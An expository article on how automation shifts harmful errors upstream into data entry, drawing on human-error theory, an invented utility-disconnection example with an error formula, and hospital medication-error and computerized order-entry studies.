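# How Automation Moves Errors Upstream into Data Entry and Intelligence Pipelines

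## What it means for an error to move upstream

An upstream error is a mistake in the information an action rests on, made before anyone decides or acts, such as a wrong address on a warrant or a wrong dose in a drug order. The claim that automation moves errors upstream is that when a machine, or a person working through a machine's list, carries out an act that used to depend on a frontline worker's judgment, the mistakes that still do harm tend to occur earlier, in the address, dose, map label or training example that led to the act.

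In an invented example, the tenant of 14 Mill Road moves out and rings the electricity company to close the account. The clerk types 41 into the form instead of 14. The customer database now shows a closed account at number 41, and overnight it sends that record to the billing system and to the contractor who looks after the meters. On Friday a program lists the sixty addresses that have a closed account and a live supply, including number 41. A supervisor sees a closed account beside each address and approves all sixty. On Monday a fitter drives to number 41, sees that the number on the gate matches the worksheet, and cuts off the electricity to a family who have never missed a bill.

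Everyone after the clerk did the job correctly. If the clerk had typed 14 and the fitter had cut off number 16, that would have been an execution error, a mistake in carrying out a correct instruction. An upstream error does not have to start with a slip, either. If the clerk had typed 14 and a new tenant had moved in on the Sunday, the fitter would have arrived with a stale record, an entry that was right when made but has since become false.

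The fitter might still have prevented the harm to the family. A lit window or a pram in the hall would have been reason enough to ring the office. Frontline judgment is the discretion that lets the person closest to the act stop when they notice something is wrong. Being there isn't enough, since the fitter stood in front of the house and looked only at its number. The person also needs some authority to challenge the database. An authoritative record is the one that staff and machines treat as the truth when sources disagree. If the family produce a paid bill and the company still goes by its closed account, the database entry is the authoritative record.

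The supervisor compared the list with the database, and the fitter compared the gate with the worksheet. Both were match checks, which test whether an action agrees with the record, as when a nurse scans a barcode against a drug order. Match checks work well against execution errors, and one would have stopped the fitter at number 16. They cannot catch the wrong 41, because it is in the record they check against. Catching it takes a reality check, which tests whether the record agrees with the world. Ringing the bell and asking whether anyone had moved out would have been enough.

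### Where the idea comes from

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote that engineers working on process plants and flight decks tended to see the human operator as unreliable and tried to remove the operator from the system. She pointed out that the designer's own errors remain and can be a major source of operating problems. She had no figures on how large a source they are. People who had collected such data were reluctant to publish them, since some types of error are easier to discover than others and investigators may disagree about where an error began.

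The operator does the tasks the designer could not automate and also monitors the machine. Bainbridge thought the monitoring was nearly hopeless. Vigilance experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Having them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installs a computer because human judgment is not good enough for the task, the human monitor also has no good basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept.

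One of her remarks is closely related to data entry. People who control a process by hand often see the result of an action within seconds and correct their own slips, while people who set up automatic equipment make the same types of slip but may get no such feedback. Her examples come from *Flight-deck automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980), which lists crew error in equipment set-up among the drawbacks of automating the cockpit. A pilot sees the horizon tilt after banking the wrong way, but may see nothing odd for some time after entering a wrong value into an autopilot. The clerk who typed 41 never sees Mill Road, and so cannot see the effect of the error there.

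The designer errors Bainbridge describes occur long before the operator starts work. James Reason's *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990) offers a general theory of this delay. Reason defined an active failure as an error or violation with an immediate bad effect, and associated it with pilots, train drivers and control room staff. A latent failure is a decision or action whose damage may lie dormant for a long time, until a local event triggers it. Latent failures are most likely to come from designers, managers, regulators and maintenance staff. Reason compared them to "resident pathogens" in a body that is not yet ill.

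Reason's numbers came from the American nuclear industry, whose Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had analysed 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984 and found 387 root causes. Human performance problems made up 52% of these, design deficiencies 33% and manufacturing deficiencies 7%. Reason judged that operators had initiated only about 8% of the total. Deficient procedures or documentation accounted for 43% of the human performance group, or about 22% of all root causes, nearly three times the operators' share. This category is the closest to a bad record. The analysis shows where causes lay, but it can't show that they had moved because it doesn't include a comparison with less automated plants.

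A decade later, in *Human error*, Reason (2000) used the word "upstream" for the workplace traps and organisational processes where he thought errors originate. He wrote that the decisions behind a latent condition may be mistaken "but they need not be", so his category is wider than upstream error as defined above. Understaffing, for example, is a latent condition but not a false piece of information. The mistyped house number fits his 1990 definition because it was an action whose damage lay dormant from the phone call until Monday morning.

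The Mill Road case fits less well with James Reason's Swiss cheese model. In that model, each defence is a slice with holes that keep opening, closing and shifting, and an accident usually happens only when the holes in many slices briefly line up. Mill Road required no such coincidence, because the supervisor's check and the fitter's check both relied on the same database entry, and the wrong house number passed both. A third check that relied on that entry would have missed the error too.

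Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, approached the subject from public administration and were more concerned with power than with accidents. They began with Michael Lipsky's idea of the street-level bureaucrat, an official who deals with citizens in person and has real discretion in applying the rules. The Dutch student grants office once employed many of them. Its officials knew most of their applicants and sometimes rang to ask how they were getting on. If the head of the department saw a student arrive by car, he or she might conclude that the student could afford to pay for a degree. By the early 1980s, officials were in practice pressing a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the students' forms, the computer produced the decisions, and a person assessed a case only if the student objected. Later,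 students increasingly entered the data themselves.

Speeding fines changed in a similar way. Until 1990, a Dutch police officer who stopped a driver could just give a warning, and a public prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed convincingly that a traffic sign had been missing. Then cameras took over most of the observation, and a central agency turned the data into fixed fines without human intervention. The new law made no allowance for a missing sign.

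Bovens and Zouridis concluded that discretion had passed to system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts, who choose how to define vague legal terms in software. They also saw benefits in this change. Earlier grants officials had given women less money on the ground that they could sew their own clothes, while software with no such rule treats the sexes alike. Research they cite found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where an expert system supported the whole decision. Most errors arose where the system supported only part of the decision and civil servants relied on it too heavily. Splitting a decision between an official and a program may work less well than leaving it to either alone.

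They confined the argument to "decision-making factories", agencies that process thousands of similar cases under a legal framework, and left open whether the same change would reach nursing and policing. In *Automated Discretion*, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) still made no general claim about the police, but they observed that algorithms were already helping to determine where forces send their officers. The update also pays more attention to the people who enter the data. In complex areas of law, staff can still influence an outcome by how they enter a case. In the two Dutch agencies studied, most of the data came from other organisations, and in most situations the receiving agency accepted it without checking its substance.

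In *Data Entry and Decision Chains*, Adelmant and Raso (2025) studied Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit for which companies and landlords supply some of the information the state uses to make decisions. They argue that such chains make it hard for everyone involved to recognise and correct errors, and that some participants do not know they are taking part in a decision. Goldsmith and Yang (2025) argue that AI in city government spreads discretion across institutional levels, professional roles and dealings with citizens, rather than simply reducing or increasing it. If they are right, "upstream" seldom refers to a single place.

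Together, these accounts do not quite establish that errors move upstream. Bainbridge studied what people still have to do once a machine runs the process. Reason asked how far back the causes of an accident lie, and his theory applies to a ferry that leaves harbour with its bow doors open as much as to a computer. Bovens and Zouridis describe a shift in discretion rather than error. An official who can no longer look beyond the file loses a chance to be unfair as well as a chance to notice that the file is wrong. The three accounts make it plausible that bad data does more of the remaining harm where nobody at the end has the means to question it, but they do not measure whether it does.

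### How much automation it takes

An error can move upstream with very little technology. The Mill Road mistake required only a form, a database and a program that filters addresses. The Dutch systems in *Automated Discretion* are hardly more complex. In 2014 computers made 77% of child benefit decisions, and they decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns people submitted each year. Zouridis and colleagues describe the software as plain calculation with the data as variables, and they quote a Norwegian scholar's remark that nobody would call a comparable system artificial intelligence.

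Machine-learned scoring is further along the range. Since about 2022, the British benefits department has used a model to predict which requests for advance payments of Universal Credit may be fraudulent. According to the legal magazine Counsel, the department trained the model on its own data about past frauds, and staff review the claims that score above a threshold. The information behind a decision therefore includes the old cases as well as the new claim. If officials once wrongly recorded honest claimants as fraudsters, those entries can affect the scores of people who had nothing to do with them. Language models, which can read a free-text report and fill in the fields that a clerk used to type, also belong in this range. "Automation" here covers everything from the web form to the language model. The differences matter when tracing the cause of an error, because a filter with a sound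 rule only passes on the mistakes it receives, while a learned model can add some of its own.

### Three meanings of "errors move upstream"

Suppose the electricity company replaces its fitters with meters that it can switch off from the office, and that the fitters had never caught a mistyped address. No one can now go to the wrong house, so cases like number 16 almost disappear. The clerks still mistype addresses at the old rate, and these errors cut off as many families as before. Bad entries now account for nearly every wrongful disconnection. The upstream share has risen because execution errors have fallen, and fewer families are wrongly disconnected overall. It would be true that most wrongful disconnections now come from bad data, but readers could not tell from that alone whether the total had risen or fallen.

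Real fitters do sometimes notice the pram in the hall. Once they are gone, wrong entries that someone used to catch get through, and more families lose their supply because of bad data, even though the clerks are no more careless than before. The interception rate, the share of upstream errors that someone catches before they cause harm, has dropped. Whether the company's customers are worse off overall depends on how many mistakes the fitters used to catch and how many they used to make.

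The company may also change how it collects the data. It closes the call centre and has departing tenants pick their address from a menu on a web page, where 14 sits directly above 14A. Some tenants now choose the wrong flat, a mistake that was rare when they gave their address aloud. The menu has created a new upstream error, but it has probably also eliminated some old ones, such as typing 41 for 14, because nobody types the address any more.

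All three changes can happen in the same organisation in the same year, but they call for different responses and different evidence. A rising share may need no response, lost interception calls for a new reality check somewhere before the switch, and an error-prone menu needs redesigning. To establish a change in share, an investigator needs counts of both kinds of error before and after the automation. To establish lost interception, the investigator needs records of the errors that frontline workers used to catch before they caused accidents. Reason thought near-miss reports indispensable for finding recurrent traps, and an organisation that never recorded its fitters' phone calls to the office cannot easily tell what it lost when those calls stopped.

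Later sections test which of these meanings fits each of four cases: hospital order entry, police address records, the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, and Israel's Lavender list.

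## How removing a check changes where errors lie

One short formula covers all three changes at the electricity company. Let N be the number of actions, e the share of them that rest on a wrong record, c the interception rate and x the share that go wrong in execution. Then, roughly:

harmful errors = N·e·(1 − c) + N·x

The first term is the number of bad records that nobody caught, and the second is the number of execution errors. The formula counts an action twice if it involves both, but at the rates used below that happens about once in 10,000 actions.

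### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative. The company makes 10,000 disconnections a year, and 2% of the addresses, or 200, are wrong. The fitters notice 60% of these errors in time, so 80 families wrongly lose their supply. The fitters also go to the wrong house in 1% of cases and cut off another 100. Bad records cause 80 of the 180 wrongful disconnections, or 44%.

The company then installs remote switches. Execution errors fall to 0.1%, or 10 a year. Nobody visits the house any more, and the office staff catch only 10% of the bad addresses, so 180 get through. The upstream share of errors rises to 95%, while the total rises only from 180 to 190.

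Suppose instead that someone phones each household before the switch and catches 60% of the bad addresses, as the fitters did. Bad records now cause 80 harms and execution errors cause 10. The upstream share of harms is 89%, almost as high as before, but the total has halved. A third version keeps the phone calls but adds a confusing web form that raises the share of wrong addresses to 3%.

| | e | c | x | Harm from bad records | Harm from execution | Total | Upstream share |
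|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitters | 2% | 60% | 1% | 80 | 100 | 180 | 44% |
| Remote switch, few catches | 2% | 10% | 0.1% | 180 | 10 | 190 | 95% |
| Remote switch, phone calls | 2% | 60% | 0.1% | 80 | 10 | 90 | 89% |
| Remote switch, phone calls, worse form | 3% | 60% | 0.1% | 120 | 10 | 130 | 92% |

The three automated versions have nearly the same upstream share, although one harms twice as many families as another. A rising share is therefore not evidence that harm has increased.

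Automation reduces total harm if x falls by more than e times the fall in c. In the example, x falls by 0.9 percentage points and e is 2%, so interception can drop by 45 points, from 60% to 15%, before customers as a group are worse off. Losing a check does less harm when the records are more accurate. If only 0.5% of addresses were wrong, cutting interception from 60% to 10% would add 25 harmful errors, while the remote switch would remove 90. If 5% were wrong, the same cut would add 250.

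The analysis so far gives every error the same weight. This is reasonable when an error means an evening without electricity, but less so for drugs, because a wrong dose can be anything from harmless to fatal.

### What two Boston hospitals measured

In 1993, when most of the hospital medication process still ran on paper, researchers counted errors and catches at each stage. From February to July, trained nurse investigators visited 11 units of Brigham and Women's Hospital and Massachusetts General Hospital at least once a day, asked staff about mistakes and read every patient's record. In *Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events*, Bates, Cullen and colleagues (1995) reported 247 drug injuries among 4,031 admissions and judged 28% of the injuries preventable. They also found 194 potential injuries, in which a dangerous mistake did no harm because of luck or because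 someone caught it.

Leape, Bates and colleagues (1995), in *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events*, then looked for the causes of the 264 events that involved an error. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists each interviewed members of their own profession and promised them confidentiality. A panel at each hospital assigned the errors, 334 in total, to four stages: a doctor orders the drug, someone copies the order onto the medication sheet, the pharmacy dispenses the drug, and a nurse gives it to the patient.

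| Stage | Errors made | Caught | Not caught | Interception rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | 130 | 63 | 67 | 48% |
| Transcription | 40 | 13 | 27 | 33% |
| Dispensing | 38 | 13 | 25 | 34% |
| Administration | 126 | 2 | 124 | 2% |
| All | 334 | 91 | 243 | 27% |

The first three stages, which are upstream of the nurse at the bedside, produced 208 errors, or 62% of the total. Staff caught 89 of these. The remaining 119 made up 49% of the errors that got through, and the other 124 came from administration. If nobody had caught any errors, the upstream share would have been 62%, even though doctors, clerks and pharmacists had made no more mistakes.

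Nurses made 86% of all catches. Of the 63 ordering errors that staff intercepted, nurses caught 55 and pharmacists 8. Without the nurses' catches, and with everything else unchanged, the interception rate for ordering errors would have fallen from 48% to 6%. This is close to the drop from 60% to 10% in the invented example.

An error in ordering passes several people before it reaches the patient, but nobody comes after the nurse to catch an error at the bedside. The low rate at the last stage therefore has little to do with how careful nurses were. Leape and colleagues observed that each additional person who handles an order adds opportunities both to make errors and to detect them. Removing a person removes both, so x and c tend to fall together.

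The study also shows that c varies a lot by type of error. Staff caught 70% of the wrong doses that doctors ordered, well above the rate for ordering errors in general.

The shares depend on how the researchers counted errors. If a doctor ordered an overdose and the patient received it, the panel recorded errors at ordering, dispensing and administration, since each person could have stopped it. Some of the 124 administration errors are therefore upstream errors that a nurse failed to catch. Under this method, ordering accounts for 47% of the errors behind actual injuries and administration for 46%. Bates and colleagues reported 56% and 34% for the same patients. They seem to have counted one stage per injury, which would explain most of the difference.

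The study covered two large teaching hospitals, and its investigators surely missed some errors. The true interception rate may also have been considerably higher, because a mistake left no record if a nurse questioned the dose by telephone and the doctor changed it before she wrote it down. The serious errors the study found were rare, about five per 10,000 doses, so the percentages in the invented example are far too high for a hospital ward.

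### What newer counts add

Recent figures by stage are similar to the older ones from Boston. On children's wards in north-west Ethiopia, *Clinical Factors Associated With Patterns of Medication Errors Among Pediatric Hospitalized Patients* (2026) found 254 errors, 40% of them in prescribing and 33% in administration, compared with 39% and 38% in Boston. Even when these shares are similar, interception rates can differ widely. At an Ethiopian emergency ward, *Medication error and associated factors among adults admitted to emergency ward* (2023) found that staff stopped only about 2% of 491 errors before they reached the patient, compared with 27% in Boston.

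Interception can also reverse how the stages rank, so that the stage with the most errors accounts for few of the harmful ones. *Analysis of Medication Errors Reported by Community Pharmacists* covers 9,046 errors reported in South Korea between 2013 and 2021. Prescribing accounted for 89.5% of all reported errors but only 10% of the harmful ones, while dispensing accounted for 6.7% of all errors and 73% of the harmful ones. Pharmacists or patients had caught most of the doctors' mistakes before anyone took the drug. Reporting exaggerates the contrast, because pharmacists see doctors' mistakes as they come in but may never learn of their own. Even so, someone who looked only at the harmful cases would conclude that prescribing errors were hardly a problem, and might then remove the check that had kept most of them from causing harm.

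Where errors appear to lie depends partly on how they are counted. An intensive care review, *Beyond Human Error* (2026), cites data from electronic ordering systems in which prescribing accounts for 63.6% of errors. The review attributes this to "digital surveillance bias", since the software records every prescription but there is no similar record of what happens at the bedside. Disguised observers watching staff in a Tehran hospital found errors in 9.8% of administrations and 6.8% of prescriptions. A hospital that computerises its orders may therefore see the upstream share of its errors rise simply because upstream errors have become easier to count.

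Even those two Tehran percentages do not show which stage produced more errors, because they have different denominators. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) pooled 61 studies in *Global Prevalence and Associated Factors of Medication Errors in Hospitalized Pediatric Patients* and found error rates of 28% for prescribing and 32% for administration. They warn against comparing the two, because one is a share of prescriptions and the other a share of doses given, and one prescription can lead to many doses.

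There is good evidence that technology can reduce x. *Implementation of Medication-Related Technology and Its Impact on Pharmacy Workflow* (2025) recorded a fall in dispensing errors from 63 to 14 per million orders over three rounds of new equipment. The evidence that c falls at the same time is much weaker. *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2022), a trial at an Australian children's hospital, found signs in the records that staff had detected 9.3% of prescribing errors on paper charts, 15.4% in the first 70 days of electronic prescribing and 17.3% a year later. Recorded detection therefore rose, though the increase may partly reflect better record-keeping.

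The Australian hospital computerised prescribing but kept nurses at the bedside, so the trial did not test the effect of removing the last human check. It does show that automation need not reduce the interception of errors. The trial's low interception rates are not comparable with Boston's 48%, because the Australian researchers counted minor errors as well as dangerous ones.

Even when a person still checks the data, they may be unable to see the error. Cho, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding the Nature of Medication Errors in an ICU*, followed 534 computer-entered prescriptions in a Korean intensive care unit and found 360 errors. By the researchers' count, nurses intercepted 94%. Nearly all of these errors were gaps, such as a missing route or diluent, which a nurse could fill from the ward's protocol. Of the 13 errors in which the dose was unclear, 8 got through, and patients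 received too much of a diuretic. Staff at three Sydney hospitals gave a similar explanation in interviews for *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time* (Kinlay, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). To catch a mistake that the software had helped to cause, a nurse had to work out from the record what the doctor had meant. A wrong number is harder to notice than an empty field because it looks like any other entry.

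### One bad record, many actions

So far we have assumed that each action has its own record. In practice, organisations reuse records. If one wrong record feeds k actions, it produces k linked errors, meaning errors with a single origin. The average error rate stays the same, but it describes what happens poorly because the errors come in groups.

Suppose 10,000 actions a year draw on only 20 records, such as standard doses or the boundaries of supply districts, and each record is used 500 times. If each record has a 2% chance of being wrong in any given year, an average of 200 actions a year are based on bad data. No single year has exactly 200, though, because each wrong record affects 500 actions. The chance that all 20 records are right is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67%, so about two years in three have no actions based on bad data, and the rest have at least 500.

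The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year lies from the average, is the square root of k·N·e·(1 − e) if records go wrong independently. With a separate record for each action it is 14, so nearly every year falls between 170 and 230. With 500 uses per record it is 313, so a few years without errors are weak evidence that the data is sound.

Linked errors have the advantage that a single repair removes them all. *Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) with Clinical Decision Support Systems (CDSSs)* (Kaushal and Bates, 2001) describes an early problem with computer ordering at Brigham and Women's Hospital. Dangerous orders that staff caught in time became more common at first because of the design of the screen for ordering potassium chloride. The fault was easy to correct once staff identified it.

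The advantage depends on write-back, meaning that someone enters the correction into the record. Suppose five people in turn use one wrong record, and each has a 60% chance of noticing the mistake. If those who notice it only avoid the error themselves, the record causes harm twice on average (5 × 0.4). If the first to notice it also corrects the record, the interception rate is the same, but the expected number of harms falls to about 0.66 (0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + 0.4⁴ + 0.4⁵).

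Cho and colleagues looked at 287 doses that nurses had given correctly despite a faulty prescription. In 60% of them, the chart afterwards showed what the doctor had prescribed, not what the nurse had given. The patient was safe, but the original mistake remained in the chart for anyone who read it later.

### Why two checks may count as one

People often respond to upstream error by adding another check. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American patient-safety organisation, sets out the usual arithmetic in *Independent Double Checks*. If one task in ten goes wrong and a second person catches 95% of the mistakes, only one task in 200 still has an error. By the same arithmetic, two checks at the electricity company that each miss 40% of bad addresses should together miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4), so 32 of 200 bad records would get through instead of 80.

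Multiplying like this is valid only if the second check is no more likely to fail when the first has failed. Engineers who assess nuclear plants have had equations for the other cases since 1983, when Swain and Guttmann published a method called THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction). If m is the chance that the second step fails on its own, and d the degree of dependence between the two, then the chance that the second fails after the first has failed is d + (1 − d)·m. THERP offers five values of d, from zero to complete dependence. With m at 40%, they give these results for the 200 bad addresses:

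| Dependence | d | Bad records that pass both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | 32 |
| Low | 5% | 34 |
| Moderate | 14.3% | 39 |
| High | 50% | 56 |
| Complete | 100% | 80 |

At complete dependence, the second check catches nothing that the first missed. The steps between zero and complete dependence are conventions. Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the values of d never had a documented basis, although engineers have used them for four decades. They made first estimates from student operators who started up a simulated reactor, and for eight pairs of actions these ranged from 20% to 100%. The estimates are very rough because each rests on only one or two runs in which both actions failed. The two pairs that reached 100% were the only ones in which both actions used the same area of the display and the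 same page of the procedure.

Some dependence comes from the way people work together. ISMP warns that when a nurse holds up a syringe and asks a colleague to confirm that it contains five units of insulin, the nurse has already suggested the answer. In a 2016 study that ISMP cites, only a quarter of practitioners thought independence was essential to a double check, and three-quarters preferred to do the check together. Hospitals can reduce this kind of dependence by having the second person work alone.

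Having people check separately does not help them catch an error in a record they all use. Every supervisor who compared the disconnection list with the database would have approved number 41, so adding more of these checks would not have caught the error. The same checks might catch 95% of addresses copied wrongly from the database to the list, but that rate does not show how many errors in the database itself they would catch.

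At one of the Boston hospitals, staff were supposed to check every order for allergies at every stage. But the pharmacists knew only of allergies noted on the order sheets, and the person who prepared those sheets rarely copied the allergies onto them, so a pharmacist could check carefully and still miss an allergy. Nurses asked patients about allergies on admission and wrote the answers on the medication sheets, which gave them a separate source. Across the two hospitals, Leape and colleagues counted 15 orders for drugs to which the patient had a known allergy, and nurses stopped ten of them.

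## How hospital order entry prevents some errors and creates others

When hospitals ordered drugs on paper, someone had to copy each order by hand, and anyone who could not read the doctor's handwriting had to guess or call the doctor. With computerized provider order entry (CPOE), clinicians type orders for drugs and tests into software that sends them straight to the pharmacy or laboratory, so nobody has to copy them.

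PSNet's *Computerized Provider Order Entry* (2019), a primer on a US government patient-safety website, lists poor handwriting, ambiguous abbreviations and gaps in the doctor's knowledge among the causes of errors in paper orders. Even a basic order entry system makes orders legible, complete and standardized. Many systems also include decision support, which suggests doses and warns about allergies and drug interactions.

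The primer places about 90% of hospital medication errors at the ordering and transcription stages. That figure looks like a mistake, because in the 1995 Boston study it links to, those two stages accounted for 62% of preventable drug injuries. Order entry acts directly on both stages but does much less to prevent errors at the bedside.

Unreadable handwriting had the accidental advantage of forcing the pharmacist to ask what the prescriber meant. A typed order for the wrong drug is as easy to read as one for the right drug, so the pharmacist will question it only if it makes no medical sense.

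### One order, step by step

Suppose a junior doctor on a night shift wants Mr Hall to have 20 mg every six hours of a drug she rarely prescribes. She has to choose the patient, drug, dose, unit and schedule, and then sign the order. Most of the screens described here come from TDS, a system that Koppel, Metlay and colleagues studied at a 750-bed teaching hospital in Philadelphia for *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* (2005).

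The doctor begins by finding Mr Hall. TDS listed patients alphabetically in small type, not by room or medical team, so Mr Hale may be on the next line. Some of the later screens did not show the patient's name, which made a wrong choice hard to notice. She could also be working in a colleague's session, because TDS let doctors enter orders at a terminal where the last user had forgotten to log out. If she picks Mr Hale and does everything else correctly, the drug will still go to the wrong man. A nurse who scans his wristband won't catch the error, because the wristband will match the order.

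Drug names were also close together, so a click one line too low could select the wrong medicine. Checking what Mr Hall was already taking could require opening up to 20 screens.

When choosing a dose, doctors looked at the numbers on the order-entry screen, which came from the pharmacy's purchasing decisions. If a drug's usual dose was 20 or 30 mg but the pharmacy stocked only 10 mg units, the screen correctly listed the 10 mg units, but some doctors mistook 10 mg for the usual or smallest effective dose and ordered it.

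An order with the right number but the wrong unit gives the wrong dose. In the 2013 Septra overdose, a doctor in San Francisco entered a dose in milligrams on a screen set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight. *The impact of health information technology on prescribing errors in hospitals* (2020), a systematic review, includes a hospital where unit errors and duplicate orders increased with order entry.

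An order entered after midnight can be scheduled for the wrong day. If the doctor decides at 11 p.m. that Mr Hall should get his first dose at 7 the next morning, but reaches a terminal at 12:30 a.m. and selects "tomorrow", the dose will come a day late.

TDS gave allergy warnings only after a doctor had placed the order, and some doctors ignored them. Junior doctors told the researchers that these late warnings encouraged them to leave allergy checks to the pharmacists. A new order also didn't cancel the old one. If Mr Hall was already taking the drug every eight hours, both schedules could run at once, and he would receive seven doses a day instead of four.

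### What order entry prevented

The early evidence for order entry came largely from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. *Effect of computerized physician order entry and a team intervention* (Bates, Leape and colleagues, 1998) compared six units there before and after the hospital introduced order entry. It counted serious medication errors that reached patients, and separated those that caused injury from those that could have. The rates are per 1,000 patient-days, where a patient-day is one day in hospital for one patient.

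| Serious errors that reached the patient | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injured the patient | 4.69 | 3.88 | −17% |
| Could have injured the patient | 5.99 | 0.98 | −84% |
| Both | 10.7 | 4.86 | −55% |

The number of serious errors that reached patients fell by more than half, but the fall in injuries was small enough to be chance. The share of these errors that caused injury rose from 44% with paper orders to 80% with order entry, so the software had mainly removed errors that would have done no harm. The count excludes errors caught in time, so it cannot show whether doctors made fewer mistakes or staff and software stopped more of them.

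Advocates of order entry often quote a larger reduction of 81%, from another study by Bates's group in 1999. It followed three medical units for seven to ten weeks in each of four years, first on paper and then with increasingly advanced software in the other three periods. Errors fell from 142 per 1,000 patient-days to 26.6. But these figures exclude missed doses, which made up more than half of all errors on paper. Most of the errors were also minor. Of the 530 in the paper period, including missed doses, only five injured a patient.

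The rate dropped to 51 with the first version of the software, rose to 74 with the second and then fell to 27. The badly designed potassium chloride screen caused 101 of the 132 errors with the second version, and none after the hospital revised it.

The mix of errors also changed. Errors in how often to give a drug fell from 43 to 4, while dose errors fell only from 81 to 40. As a result, dose errors rose from a third of all errors with paper orders to four-fifths in the last period. A form can require the doctor to choose a frequency from a list, but it is much harder for software to detect a plausible dose that is wrong for a particular patient.

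Later studies have found similar results. PSNet cites a 2013 meta-analysis in which order entry reduced the likelihood of a prescribing error by 48%, but describes order entry's effect on drug injuries as less clear. It gives two possible reasons: order entry without decision support may prevent mostly trivial errors, and it may not affect the many errors made when drugs are dispensed and administered. Injuries are also rare, so a study of a few wards may miss a real improvement.

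Results for children were weaker. *Effect of computer order entry on prevention of serious medication errors* reports that a commercial system reduced serious errors that reached hospitalised children by only 7%, and that the injury rate did not change. It also reports problems with the screens, particularly for selecting children's drugs and doses.

Software can also reduce the total number of errors while introducing new ones. *An Observational Study of the Impact of a Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Hernandez, Majoul and colleagues, 2015) found that prescribing errors fell by 92% on an orthopaedic ward in Paris, while the rate of duplicated treatment rose from 0.4% to 1.8%. PSNet describes another study in which prescribing errors became less common overall, but problems with the system accounted for almost half of those that remained.

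### The Philadelphia study and its critics

Koppel, a sociologist, and his colleagues were originally studying stress and prescribing errors among junior doctors, but the order entry software kept coming up in interviews. Between 2002 and 2004 they held 32 one-to-one interviews and five focus groups, followed doctors and nurses at work, and watched pharmacists review orders. They then surveyed 261 junior doctors, 88% of those who regularly ordered drugs through the system.

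The researchers identified 22 ways in which the hospital's order entry system, TDS, could make a medication error more likely. Ten came from information scattered across systems that did not communicate. For example, the hospital generally approved antibiotics for three days, and on the second day staff put a renewal sticker on the patient's paper chart. But doctors mainly used the electronic chart when ordering drugs, so they missed the sticker, and the antibiotic stopped. Some of these gaps in treatment continued indefinitely because staff could not tell whether a doctor had ended the treatment on purpose. Of the junior doctors surveyed, 83% had seen an unintended gap in the previous three months.

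The other 12 arose because the software fit poorly with the way people worked. TDS cancelled a patient's drugs at surgery. Afterwards the surgeon had to reorder them, a recovery nurse had to activate the orders, and a doctor had to reactivate each drug in the system. Surgical trainees said they sometimes forgot this last step. When the computer was down during a room change, the pharmacy sent drugs to the old room, where a new patient might receive them. In another case, a drug to prevent organ rejection was not on the hospital's standard list, so doctors had to enter it on a separate part of the screen. The order never reached the pharmacy, and staff overlooked it for six days.

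Some of the problems made the record less reliable. To record a dose, a nurse had to stop the drug round, find a free terminal, log on and enter each drug separately. Nurses said they recorded up to 60% of doses later, often at the end of the shift. When the exact time of a dose mattered, doctors who knew this went to the nurse, whose memory they trusted more than the official computer record.

The abstract overstates the survey's results. According to the abstract, three-quarters of the junior doctors had observed each of the error risks, and the researchers inferred that these risks occurred at least weekly. In the detailed results, between 51% and 92% of the doctors had met a given problem at least once in three months, and between 22% and 55% had met it a few times a week or more. The survey also covered only ten of the 22 risks.

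Critics soon raised objections, which Chin (2005) collected in *Technology can cause medication errors, study finds*. The researchers had studied one hospital, whose software dated from the late 1960s. The manufacturer, Eclipsys, had stopped selling it in the late 1990s, and the hospital had replaced it in 2004. Bates objected that the researchers had not measured whether order entry raised or lowered the error rate. Koppel accepted that newer systems had fewer of these problems, but he had seen those systems create new ones.

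Bates's objection is the strongest. The survey recorded doctors' memories of risky situations, not injuries, and didn't compare order entry with paper. Koppel and colleagues acknowledged this, adding that many of the errors had also occurred on paper and that pharmacists still reviewed every order and rejected about 4%. The study therefore cannot show that order entry did more harm than good, but it does show in detail how a screen can lead a competent doctor to enter a wrong order. The Boston group's trouble with potassium chloride is independent evidence that this happens. The age of TDS matters less for this narrower conclusion. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, both the people in the industry who dismissed the study and the readers who were alarmed by it overlooked how closely the software depends on the people around it.

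### Did order entry increase child deaths?

Nine months later, a study from Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh reported a higher death rate after the hospital switched to a commercial order entry system over six days. *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation* (Han, Carcillo and colleagues, 2005) covered 1,942 children who had arrived from other hospitals for specialist care. In the 13 months before the change, 39 of 1,394 children died. In the five months after it, 36 of 548 died, compared with about 15 expected at the old rate. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers estimated that the odds of death were 3.28 times as high as before.

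Two other children's hospitals had different results. *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006) covers 2,533 admissions to an intensive care unit in Seattle, which used the same system as Pittsburgh. In 2010, Christopher Longhurst and colleagues published a study of nearly 100,000 discharges from Lucile Packard Children's Hospital at Stanford.

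| Hospital | Patients | Death rate before | Death rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | Children transferred from other hospitals | 2.80% | 6.57% |
| Seattle | All intensive care patients | 4.22% | 3.46% |
| Seattle | Intensive care patients transferred from other hospitals | 9.6% | 6.29% |
| Stanford | All inpatients except obstetric patients | 1.01% | 0.72% |

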